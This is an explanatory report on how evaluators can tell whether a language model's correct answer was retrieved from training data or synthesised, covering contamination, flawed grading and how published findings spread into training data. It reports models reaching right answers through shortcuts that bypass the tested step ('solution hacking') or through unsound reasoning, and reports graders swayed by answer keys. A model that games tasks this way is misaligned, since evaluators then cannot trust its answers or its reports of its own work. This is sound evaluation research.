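# Telling Synthesis from Retrieval in Correct Language Model Answers

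## What retrieval and synthesis mean for a correct answer

Evaluators usually test a language model by asking it questions and counting the correct answers. The model can reach a correct answer by retrieval, by synthesis, or by luck. Retrieval means recalling training text that already contains the answer, in the same words or others. Synthesis means combining facts or methods that no single training text had already combined into that answer. The answer looks the same whether the model retrieved or synthesized it, so an evaluator who wants to tell the two apart needs other evidence, such as dates, altered versions of the question, or the model's written reasoning.

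### Training, test questions and written reasoning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) outlines the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, a large part of them text from the internet. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the right token more likely. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and code. Unless someone connects the finished model to a search tool, it has no documents to consult, and anything it recalls comes from its weights.

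Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which they say the training data contain little or nothing. For example, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026, so a model with an earlier cutoff cannot have learned a proof of any of them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each consisting of a question and the answer its makers consider correct. The makers often take an item from a published result, called the source finding. The publication's explanation or derivation of that result is called the source mechanism. Many items are multiple-choice, and a program marks the model's choice right or wrong.

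Most leading models now write step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Developers train models to do this because breaking a hard problem into smaller steps improves the results. An evaluator can read the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, but has to check case by case how accurate that record is.

### The routes to a correct answer

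This example item and the study behind it are invented. A town replaces the orange sodium lamps along its roads with white LED lamps. Over the next three summers, does the seed crop of an evening-flowering herb on the verges (A) rise, (B) fall or (C) stay the same? The correct answer is B. The source finding is that ecologists in the study counted fewer seeds. The source mechanism is their explanation that white lamps give off more blue light than sodium lamps, blue light attracts moths, moths circling a lamp don't visit flowers, and the herb has no other pollinator.

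A model that guesses has a one in three chance of choosing B. A model that uses a shortcut can do better. Questions about human interference with wild plants tend to have a decline as the answer, so the model can pick "fall" without considering lamps or moths.

A model can recall an answer verbatim if its training data contained the study's abstract, or the benchmark item together with its answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Chinese model that had only been pre-trained, did this on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. After solving the problem it was given, the model wrote out the next four in order, each with its reference solution, though none of them was in the input. The text matched the original down to the misspelling "examble", which is hard to explain unless the training data contained a copy of the test.

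Recall of a paraphrase or summary leaves no such trace. Suppose that a newspaper reported the imaginary study under the headline "Valley loses wildflowers to new street lights". No sentence in the article matches the paper or the test item, but a model that had learned from it only has to turn "loses wildflowers" into "fall". Researchers use the term "semantic duplicate" for a training text that has the same content as a test question in different words. If the article also explained about the moths, the model can recall that explanation along with the result, but otherwise it has to get the explanation from somewhere else.

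Now suppose that the training data contain nothing on this study but include dozens of others in which something kept insects away from a plant and the plant set less seed. The model treats the herb as one more such case. It applies a familiar method to reach an answer that is new to it.

A new combination of known facts requires more of the model. Here no training text connects street lighting with seeds in any species. A lighting manual gives the colour spectra of the two lamps, an insect guide describes moths flying towards blue light, and a regional flora lists moths as the herb's only pollinator. The model has to combine these three facts and infer the answer.

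Verbatim recall and recall of a paraphrase are both retrieval. Applying a familiar method and combining known facts both count as synthesis, because no single text already contained the full answer, though the amount of work involved varies widely. Guesses and shortcuts are neither. In practice, a model may also combine these routes. For example, it may half-recall the headline, settle on "fall", and then build a good account of the moths to go with it.

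### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction differently in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, proposing three terms. Memorisation is the capacity to reproduce or retrieve a previously seen sequence of tokens "with near token-exact fidelity", and it typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof ("appeal to ignorance"), which a model can answer from a stored definition.

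They use "comprehension" to mean factual associations between tokens that remain after paraphrase and minor changes. In one of their examples, the question is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. The association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option, without any intermediate steps.

Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. Nwadike and colleagues write it as a series of states. From a question x the system computes s₁ = f₁(x), then s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, until the first step k at which a test H(x, sₖ) equals 1, meaning it has reached the goal. A fixed recipe can also have many steps, but in a search the results of earlier steps determine both what the next step is and when to stop. In the street-lamp item, once a model establishes that moths pollinate the herb,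 its next step is to determine what attracts moths. If the pollinator had been a bee that flies only by day, the second step would have been different and the answer would probably have been C.

Nwadike and colleagues' three terms work well enough for their own question, which is whether a model computed its answer in steps. The terms work less well for deciding whether the model had already read the answer. The model that learned from the newspaper article reproduces no token sequence, so its answer is not memorisation as defined, and it carries out no search, so the answer is not reasoning. Under the definitions, that leaves comprehension, because the association holds up under paraphrase. But comprehension also covers the model that merely associates human interference with decline, and an evaluator needs to separate the two because only the first had the finding in its training data.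 Nwadike and colleagues' remarks on contamination suggest that the first model's answer is memorisation after all, because they write that the evaluation is reduced to memorisation when test examples "or near-duplicates" appear in the training data. A paraphrased finding therefore falls between the categories, since its wording is too far from the original for memorisation and its content is too specific for a general association.

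Nwadike and colleagues list under comprehension a sample item from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. It asks which feature of a feedforward neural network its best parameter values depend on when the network is analysed with perturbation theory, a method of approximation. The answer is the ratio of depth to width, and the official rationale cites a 2022 textbook. But one model might have learned this from the textbook, another from lecture notes, and a third might in principle derive it. A label on the question cannot distinguish these models, because retrieval depends on what was in a particular model's training data.

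### Why synthesis comes in degrees

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that announcements of mathematical results by AI often omit important facts, including "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". He does not elaborate, but Adamczewski and Bloom take up the phrase and describe a spectrum. At one end, the solution is already in the literature, and hence in the training data, and the model reproduces it. Nearer the other end, the model applies published results and techniques to the problem or combines them in a new way, and its work can count as genuine research.

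The spectrum has no clear endpoint at which solutions stop drawing on prior literature. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing ideas, and that an overlooked tweak to existing methods may solve even a famously difficult problem. Experts may need considerable time to determine which kind of solution they have.

The street-lamp item shows that the amount of synthesis an answer requires can vary by degrees. If three separate texts supply the three facts, the model has to connect them all itself. If another text reports that white lamps reduce moths' visits to flowers, the model only has to make the step from visits to seeds. If a further text reports a smaller seed crop in a closely related herb under the same lamps, the model has to do little more than substitute one plant's name for the other. An answer counts as synthesis if no text contains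 the answer itself, but one that barely meets this definition may deserve very little credit.

Practice also affects where a task falls between retrieval and synthesis. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school-style word problems and another that has seen ten thousand. The next problem may still require step-by-step reasoning from the first model, while for the second it can be closer to muscle memory.

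In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe a continuum, based on how much a model transforms information to reach an answer. Knowledge retrieval involves little or no transformation, while reasoning means deriving something by inference, calculation, comparison or tracking changing states. Most tasks need both, so they sort their 24 benchmarks only by which one dominates. Their scale is related to the one from retrieval to synthesis but differs from it, because a model may calculate at length to reach a result that was already in its training data.

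All reasoning involves some recall, since inference has to start from facts. Reasoning can also help recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines why models answer factual questions better when they write a reasoning trace first. Most of the benefit came from writing down related facts, which made the wanted fact easier to recall. Breaking complex questions into steps doesn't appear to explain the gain, because questions that call for several steps improved no more than simple ones. A long trace can therefore precede plain retrieval, so its length is poor evidence of synthesis.

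Models can also apply methods that appeared in their training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The ranking used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an output would change if a given document had counted for more in training. The answers to 55% of the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% did for the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were present elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, and the most influential documents often demonstrated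 the procedure in a formula or in code.

That is the application of a familiar method, as seen in the training data. The tasks were easy (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations) and the models were small by current standards, so the result does not settle how a frontier model arrives at a research-level answer. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports a consistent result with later models. Giving a model relevant definitions and theorems improved its answers, and giving it solution plans and checking strategies generally improved them more.

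### What depends on the distinction

The difference between retrieval and synthesis matters when using a benchmark score to predict performance on questions that nobody has answered yet. A model that retrieves well is useful as a reference work, but its score reflects what was in its training data, which does not contain the answers to those questions.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gives an idea of how far off a prediction can be. On average, nine models correctly answered 84.9% of genuine riddles but 50.7% of "riddle riddles", lookalikes that call for a literal answer and were unlikely to be in the training data. Given the first 40% of a genuine riddle, models reproduced the rest almost word for word in up to 43% of cases, so recall very probably contributed to the higher score. Recall may not explain the whole gap, because models also lose points on the lookalikes if they tend to give a clever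 answer where a plain one is correct. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly avoided this error.

Rankings can change too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recomputes the scores of four models over 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every item that a model could write out unprompted. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted scores could be too low, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. They could also be too high, because the matching rule accepts no paraphrases and so misses any answer that a model had learned in other words.

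None of this justifies presuming that correct answers are retrieved. *MemoReason* (2026) tests whether models skip the necessary steps and recall a memorised response, and finds that this is not the main effect of memorisation in recent models. Other tests use problems with no published solution to recall. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose contributors had never posted their solutions online. Four AI systems attempted the problems, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of them. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that success on open problems directly measures what people ultimately want to know, and in their benchmark run one model resolved two of the 68 conjectures.

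Most benchmarks offer no such assurance. On a hundred items like the street-lamp question, each made from a published paper, a model that had learned from the newspaper coverage and a model that had worked out the ecology could both score 90. Only the second model's score would be a reason to consult it about a town whose lamps nobody has studied.

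## What a correct final answer leaves undecided

Outcome-only grading means scoring a model's final answer and ignoring how the model reached it. An answer scores 1 if it is equivalent to the question's reference answer a* and 0 if it isn't, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. The two models that scored 90 on the street-lamp questions look the same under this rule.

### Why evaluators grade only the answer

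A program can compare thousands of answers with a key in seconds, but judging a derivation usually takes an expert. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They recruited physicists to find the first false step in each solution, but had the resources to cover only 174 of them.

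Annotators also agree more easily on answers than on reasoning. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86% on whether the reasoning contained an error, and 43% on which step had the first error. And because every model's answers are graded against the same key, evaluators can compare scores across models.

The answer key can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer incorrect or unphysical for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert audits found faults in all six physics benchmarks examined, such as incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes, and that the benchmarks therefore substantially understated what frontier models can do. So grading only the final answer also marks some sound work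 wrong. When a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, this suggests that it has seen the key, although a common misconception could have misled both the model and the question's writer.

### Answer format and lucky hits

A guess is more likely to be correct when there are fewer answers to choose from. BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark, offers two. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) paired each of 200 journal abstracts with a coherent altered version that reports a substantially different result, then asked language models and neuroscience experts to pick the original. The 15 models averaged 81.4% and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%, while random guessing would average 50%.

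To estimate how much of this could be luck, suppose a test-taker knows a share p of the answers and picks at random among k options for the rest. Its accuracy is a = p + (1 − p)/k, and the lucky share of its correct answers is (1 − p)/(ka). With two options, an accuracy of 81.4% implies that p is about 63% and that 23% of the correct answers are lucky. For the experts, the lucky share is 58%. With four options, the same 81.4% would imply a lucky share of only about 8%. These figures are rough because real test-takers often have a partial idea of the answer.

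The models wrote no reasoning in this test. Luo and colleagues computed each abstract's perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising abstract as the model's choice. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, rivalled or beat the experts after training only on two decades of neuroscience literature, including versions trained on the text in reverse order. Still, the models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they must have used the background and methods as well as the wording of the result.

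Luo and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. They compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since a passage that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed signs of memorisation, but BrainBench didn't. However, for models whose training data they knew, the results for texts inside the data overlapped heavily with those for texts outside it, so the check can miss an article that appeared only once in a model's training data. As further evidence against memorisation, they found that the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones.

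Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of question format with *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 questions about the outcomes of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options, 32% ask for a free-form answer, and 28% ask for a number within an accepted range. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%. Models generally did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on numerical ones. Because the questions in each format might have differed in difficulty, Sehwag and colleagues also rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones, and accuracy dropped in essentially every model family.

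Luck is one reason for the drop. If each multiple-choice question has a single correct option, picking options at random and leaving everything else blank would score 10 to 13% on the whole benchmark, not far below the weakest model. Another reason, according to Sehwag and colleagues, is that a list of options lets a model compare candidates and recognise the best match without having to come up with it. An evaluator cannot use the models' stated confidence to identify lucky guesses, because the models were right about 20% of the time however confident they claimed to be. The experts' accuracy, by contrast, rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable.

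The street-lamp item could also have an open format that asks for the percentage change in the seed crop. This would remove most lucky guesses, since a model that merely associates human interference with decline would almost never give the right number. But a model trained on the study's abstract could still retrieve it.

### Correct answers with unsound reasoning

Even on open-ended questions, a correct answer often comes with reasoning that doesn't support it. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards for correct final answers. The test set included 146 competition problems with a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience and access to the official solutions checked the reasoning in three rounds, each by a different checker. The answers were correct for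 80.1% of the problems, but the reasoning for only 39.7%.

| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answer | Sound reasoning | Sound reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning (olympiad problems from an online forum) | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
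| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of flawed OpenMathReasoning solutions, but by the counts in its own table this is the share of sound ones among the solutions with correct answers.)

Logical fallacies were the main error in 59.8% of the flawed solutions. Guessing, such as spotting a pattern in a few cases and never proving it, was the main error in 34.1%. For an argument to count as sound, every step had to follow from the problem and the steps before it, so an argument with a gap counted as unsound even if a reader could have filled the gap.

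Newer models still do this, some much more often than others. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the question was meant to test. They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had a panel of three models look for such shortcuts. The panel flagged 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% of those from GPT-5.5 and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference.

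Some of these shortcuts are visibly retrieval. In physics and chemistry, models often recalled the crucial formula or compound and then checked only that it fitted the information in the question. Other flagged solutions look sounder. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one product matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right. Ren and colleagues still count the solution as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory.

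Ren and colleagues also told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so somewhat more than half of the drop in accuracy came from answers that relied on shortcuts.

Yeadon and colleagues found far fewer serious failures in their physics solutions, which came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the error didn't matter because the model corrected it, it concerned a side issue, or it didn't change the answer. Only the other two reached the correct answer through an argument that failed. In part of one of these questions, the model had to determine whether fitting a mute to the bridge of a violin moves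 a resonance frequency up or down. It answered "down" on the grounds that an amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer is still correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

### Why the measured rates differ

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no mismatch between answers and reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They mainly studied generative reward models, which help train other models by writing a critique of two responses to the same request and choosing the better one. These models' correct choices often came with flawed critiques, 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small specialised model. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since a mathematics problem has so many that invalid reasoning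 rarely reaches the correct one, whereas a choice between two responses is easy to guess.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a lucky choice. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. A human expert preferred response B, mainly because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 chose B for largely the same reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but it praised the response's emoji and clear labels and matched none of the expert's four points. Across the test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini gave the experts' reasons about half as often as o3.

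The number of possible answers can't explain why MATH-500 and Guo and colleagues' olympiad problems gave such different results, since both have open-ended answers. Difficulty is a more likely cause, because a model that can solve a problem properly has little need for a shortcut. Ren and colleagues used the same panel of judges at three levels of difficulty and flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy mathematics problems, 38.3% at competition level and 41.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include both right and wrong answers.

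The difference in graders could also have contributed to the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the MATH-500 solutions by comparing them with reference solutions, while Guo and colleagues used human graders. But lenient grading by Gemini probably can't explain the whole gap, because when Guo and colleagues tested the same model as a judge on their own data, it scored 83% at identifying unsound solutions (on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms).

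The studies also differ in what they count as a flaw. Guo and colleagues count a missing justification as an error, but Yeadon and colleagues, who look for false statements, do not. In the reward-modelling study, a critique fails if it doesn't sufficiently match the main points of a human critique, so one that gives different but valid reasons can fail. Results also depend on the subject. In the experiment with instructions against shortcuts, Ren and colleagues flagged only 5.2% of the correct physics answers, which is much closer to the result of Yeadon and colleagues.

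An evaluator therefore can't apply a rate from one benchmark to another. The quality of the reasoning also doesn't show where the answer came from, because a model can make mistakes in its trace while truly synthesizing an answer, and can produce a flawless trace by reciting a published derivation.

### How a correct answer misleads the grader

Grading the reasoning as well as the answer is also difficult because a correct answer makes graders overlook flaws. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,001 flawed solutions that have correct answers. The researchers took school and competition mathematics problems with good solutions and either deleted a premise from the question, shuffled the solution's steps, removed an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument for the known answer. They checked all the results by hand.

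In one problem, a boy has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. A circular solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives 20 as the only possible answer. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation that it didn't contain.

Nine reasoning models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, and they rejected at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the flawed solutions had correct answers, OpenAI's o1 rejected only 25.2% of them, GPT-5 rejected 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, rejected 83.4%. A correct answer affected people's judgment less. On a set of easier problems, 195 participants rejected 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers and 80.3% of those with wrong ones.

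Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models, which are trained specifically to score each step of a solution, and Jev, a model that scores the solution as a whole. The four models caught 69.5% to 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but 41.6% to 67.8% of those with correct answers. They caught 74% to 91% of the circular arguments, but only 18% to 49% of the solutions with a missing step.

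Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be part of the problem. To label a step automatically, developers often have a language model continue the solution from that step many times, then score the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. A strong model can fill gaps in the reasoning as it continues, so a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones may still score highly.

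Whether a missing step counts as a flaw is partly a matter of convention. The human participants were close to chance on these solutions. The grading instructions listed logical leaps as errors, but none of the six worked examples showed one. A missing step still matters for telling synthesis from retrieval, because we would expect one from a model that recalled an answer and then wrote an explanation for it. If the trace for the street-lamp item reads "white lamps attract moths, so the seed crop falls", it omits the fact that moths pollinate the herb, and a grader who knows that "fall" is correct can easily supply that link without noticing.

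Sun and colleagues also tested whether the final answer affected the verdict. They took flawed solutions that four smaller models had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the altered solutions. Rejecting a solution with a wrong answer is reasonable, but these models had accepted the same steps before, which suggests that their approval depended largely on the answer.

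Giving the grader an answer key has a similar effect. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check physics solutions for errors, with and without the reference answer. With it, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that had wrong answers. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, their detection rate fell by 8 points (95% interval for the change: −20 to +3), so there is no evidence that the key helped. Overall performance still seemed much better, because balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound solutions passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 while catching none of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

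They then gave seven of the graders a false key for 82 flawed solutions, presenting each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The share of these solutions that the graders flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no key. In 98 of the 177 cases where a grader had pinpointed the first error without a key, it passed the solution when given the false one. Strong graders were just as vulnerable. Claude Fable 5's detection rate, for example, fell from 83% to 19%.

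### Rules for grading the reasoning

Whoever grades the reasoning should not see the answer key or know whether the answer was correct. Ren and colleagues worked this way, checking the final answers separately. Removing the final answer from the trace also makes sense, because the graders in Sun and colleagues' study often solved the problem themselves and checked whether the answers matched. This helps only partly, since the last few steps may give the answer away. Yeadon and colleagues also tried revealing a solution one step at a time, but then the grader makes a separate decision at each step, and false alarms accumulate in long solutions. A rubric built from the source has to list the expected steps, but it needn't reveal whether the model's answer was right.

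The evaluator should also plant traces that are known to be bad, but have correct answers, among those to be graded. These should include missing steps as well as obvious nonsense, because a grader that catches every circular argument may still miss most gaps. The set should also include sound traces, because a grader can catch most flaws by flagging almost everything. One of Yeadon and colleagues' graders, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, caught 97% of the flawed solutions this way and passed only 8% of the sound ones. Planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own, which is the reason Yeadon and colleagues give for not using them. Some of the bad traces should therefore be real ones in which experts have found an error.

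Finally, the evaluator should have experts grade a sample and measure how often the grader agrees with them. The agreement rate alone is not enough, because it can be high even when the grader catches no errors. Of Yeadon and colleagues' 154 solutions with correct answers, 130 were free of errors, so a grader that passed them all would agree with the experts 84% of the time. Ren and colleagues' panel agreed with PhD-level experts only 75% of the time, but it found 61% of the solutions the experts considered hacked, while wrongly flagging 17% of the others.

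Those two error rates also affect how to interpret the panel's results. If a grader catches a share c of flawed traces and wrongly flags a share b of sound ones, then a true flaw rate f produces an observed rate of cf + b(1 − f). With c = 0.61 and b = 0.17, the observed and true rates are equal at about 30%. The grader undercounts flaws when the true rate is above that point and overcounts them when it is below. Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported in a sample where experts had labelled 35% of the solutions as hacked. For a model that rarely takes shortcuts, the same error rates would make the panel's figure too high. The error rates may also change with difficulty, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. An evaluator therefore needs an expert-graded sample from the same benchmark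 and from models of similar strength.

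## How a published finding spreads into training data

Whether a model could have retrieved an answer depends on exposure, which means that its training data contained text stating the source finding or its mechanism. That text need not be the original publication, because findings spread into abstracts, news stories, forum posts, textbooks and machine-written text, which mostly repeat them in other words. This spread is called data diffusion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes contamination as most serious for benchmarks that ask a model to reproduce or discover results, because their answers come from published papers that are very likely in the training data.

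### From preprint to textbook

As a finding spreads, later texts nearly always keep the result, sometimes keep the mechanism, and rarely keep the exact wording. Suppose the invented street-lamp study first appears as a preprint, a version researchers post online before peer review. The preprint contains the smaller seed crop, the full explanation about moths, and the original sentences. Its abstract, which indexing sites copy, has to give the result but may have room for only a phrase about moths. A review article covering eighty studies might describe this one in half a sentence, such as "seed set fell in one moth-pollinated herb". That is enough to answer the benchmark question, and "moth-pollinated" reveals part of the mechanism.

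In *When Medical News Comes from Press Releases*, Taylor, Long and colleagues (2015) traced one finding through 312 news stories. A paper in the *British Journal of Cancer* had pooled earlier studies, linked eating 50 grams of processed meat a day to a 19% higher risk of pancreatic cancer, and suggested nitrites as a possible cause. About 85% of the stories drew largely or wholly on one of three texts: the journal's press release, a BBC article, and a page on the British health website NHS Choices. Of these stories, 137 reproduced the NHS Choices text word for word. Most of the others were shorter than the text they drew on, and shorter stories covered fewer of the points Taylor and colleagues looked for.

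The proposed nitrite mechanism was open to doubt, and the journal published a critique of it six months later, but only two of the 312 stories mentioned any controversy. Taylor and colleagues didn't count how many stories gave the mechanism, so their study can't show how often mechanisms are repeated in coverage. It does suggest that training data drawn from these stories would contain the result hundreds of times and the doubts about the mechanism hardly ever.

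News stories and social media posts also change the wording. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, paired sentences from papers with sentences from news stories and tweets, and had annotators judge whether both described the same finding. For matching pairs, the average edit distance was 0.71 for news and 0.75 for tweets, where 0 means identical text. These averages show how different two statements of one finding can be, but they don't describe typical coverage, because the researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of similarity. In one example, a paper associates higher magnesium intake with a lower risk of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death, and the tweet is "#Magnesium saves lives".

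That tweet also turns an association into a cause. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) examines this kind of change, along with changes in certainty, generality and sensationalism. A distorted report can still reveal a benchmark answer. "New street lights are wiping out wildflowers" exaggerates the street-lamp study, but it contains enough information for a model to choose "fall".

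A forum thread can restore the mechanism that the news left out. Someone posts the newspaper article, and a reader who knows some ecology replies that the lamps are probably drawing moths away from the flowers. That reply states the mechanism even though its writer never saw the paper. Textbooks may restore it too, since they tend to include studies that illustrate a principle. A textbook would probably mention the moths and omit the name of the town.

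Machine-written text often broadens a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a limited claim about a study's participants into a general claim, a present-tense claim or a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, while the Claude models did so much less often. These models are now old, and newer ones may overgeneralize less. But an overgeneralized summary could turn "the herb set fewer seeds on the verges we studied" into "LED street lighting reduces seed production in wild plants". A model trained on that sentence has already seen the answer to the original question and to similar questions about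 other plants.

### Why removing the paper is not enough

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes direct contamination, in which the test item itself reaches the training data, from derivative contamination, in which the material used to write the item does. Contamination is direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. Privacy wouldn't have prevented exposure for a private genomics benchmark made from published case reports, because the reports were online before anyone wrote the questions. A developer might also try to prevent exposure by deleting the source paper from the training data.

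Deleting the paper leaves the texts about it, which are hard to trace by name. *Linking Health News to Research Literature* (2021) reports that only 27% of about 146,000 health press releases have a link containing the paper's DOI, its permanent identifier. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* reports that 78% of 130 health news items gave neither a full reference nor a link to the article.

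Developers also use string-based filters, which delete training text that shares a long enough run of characters or words with a test item. A typical threshold is 13 consecutive words. The newspaper article on the street-lamp study would almost certainly pass such a filter.

Comparing meanings by computer is better but unreliable. In an example from Wright and colleagues, a standard similarity model scored two sentences at 0.88 out of 1 because both were about the sweetener erythritol and body fat. Human annotators gave the pair the lowest possible rating for how closely the findings matched. Another pair, about men who began offending as adults, scored only 0.38, although annotators considered the findings nearly the same.

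### Searching an open training set for duplicates

Soft contamination is training on semantic duplicates of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common these duplicates are in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They used four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competition programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects) and ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles).

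Spiesberger and colleagues first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 350 million passages in total. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took 100 candidates per training dataset from the most similar 0.1% of passages.

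High similarity does not guarantee the same content, so they then had Gemini 3 Flash judge each pair. A passage counted as a duplicate if it contained the same task as the test item or a harder task that included it. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether the passage in each flagged pair gave the algorithm needed for the test problem.

To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent. It missed a larger share of the pairs in which the training task was harder than the test task (30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP). It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

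The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems, but none for MuSR. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

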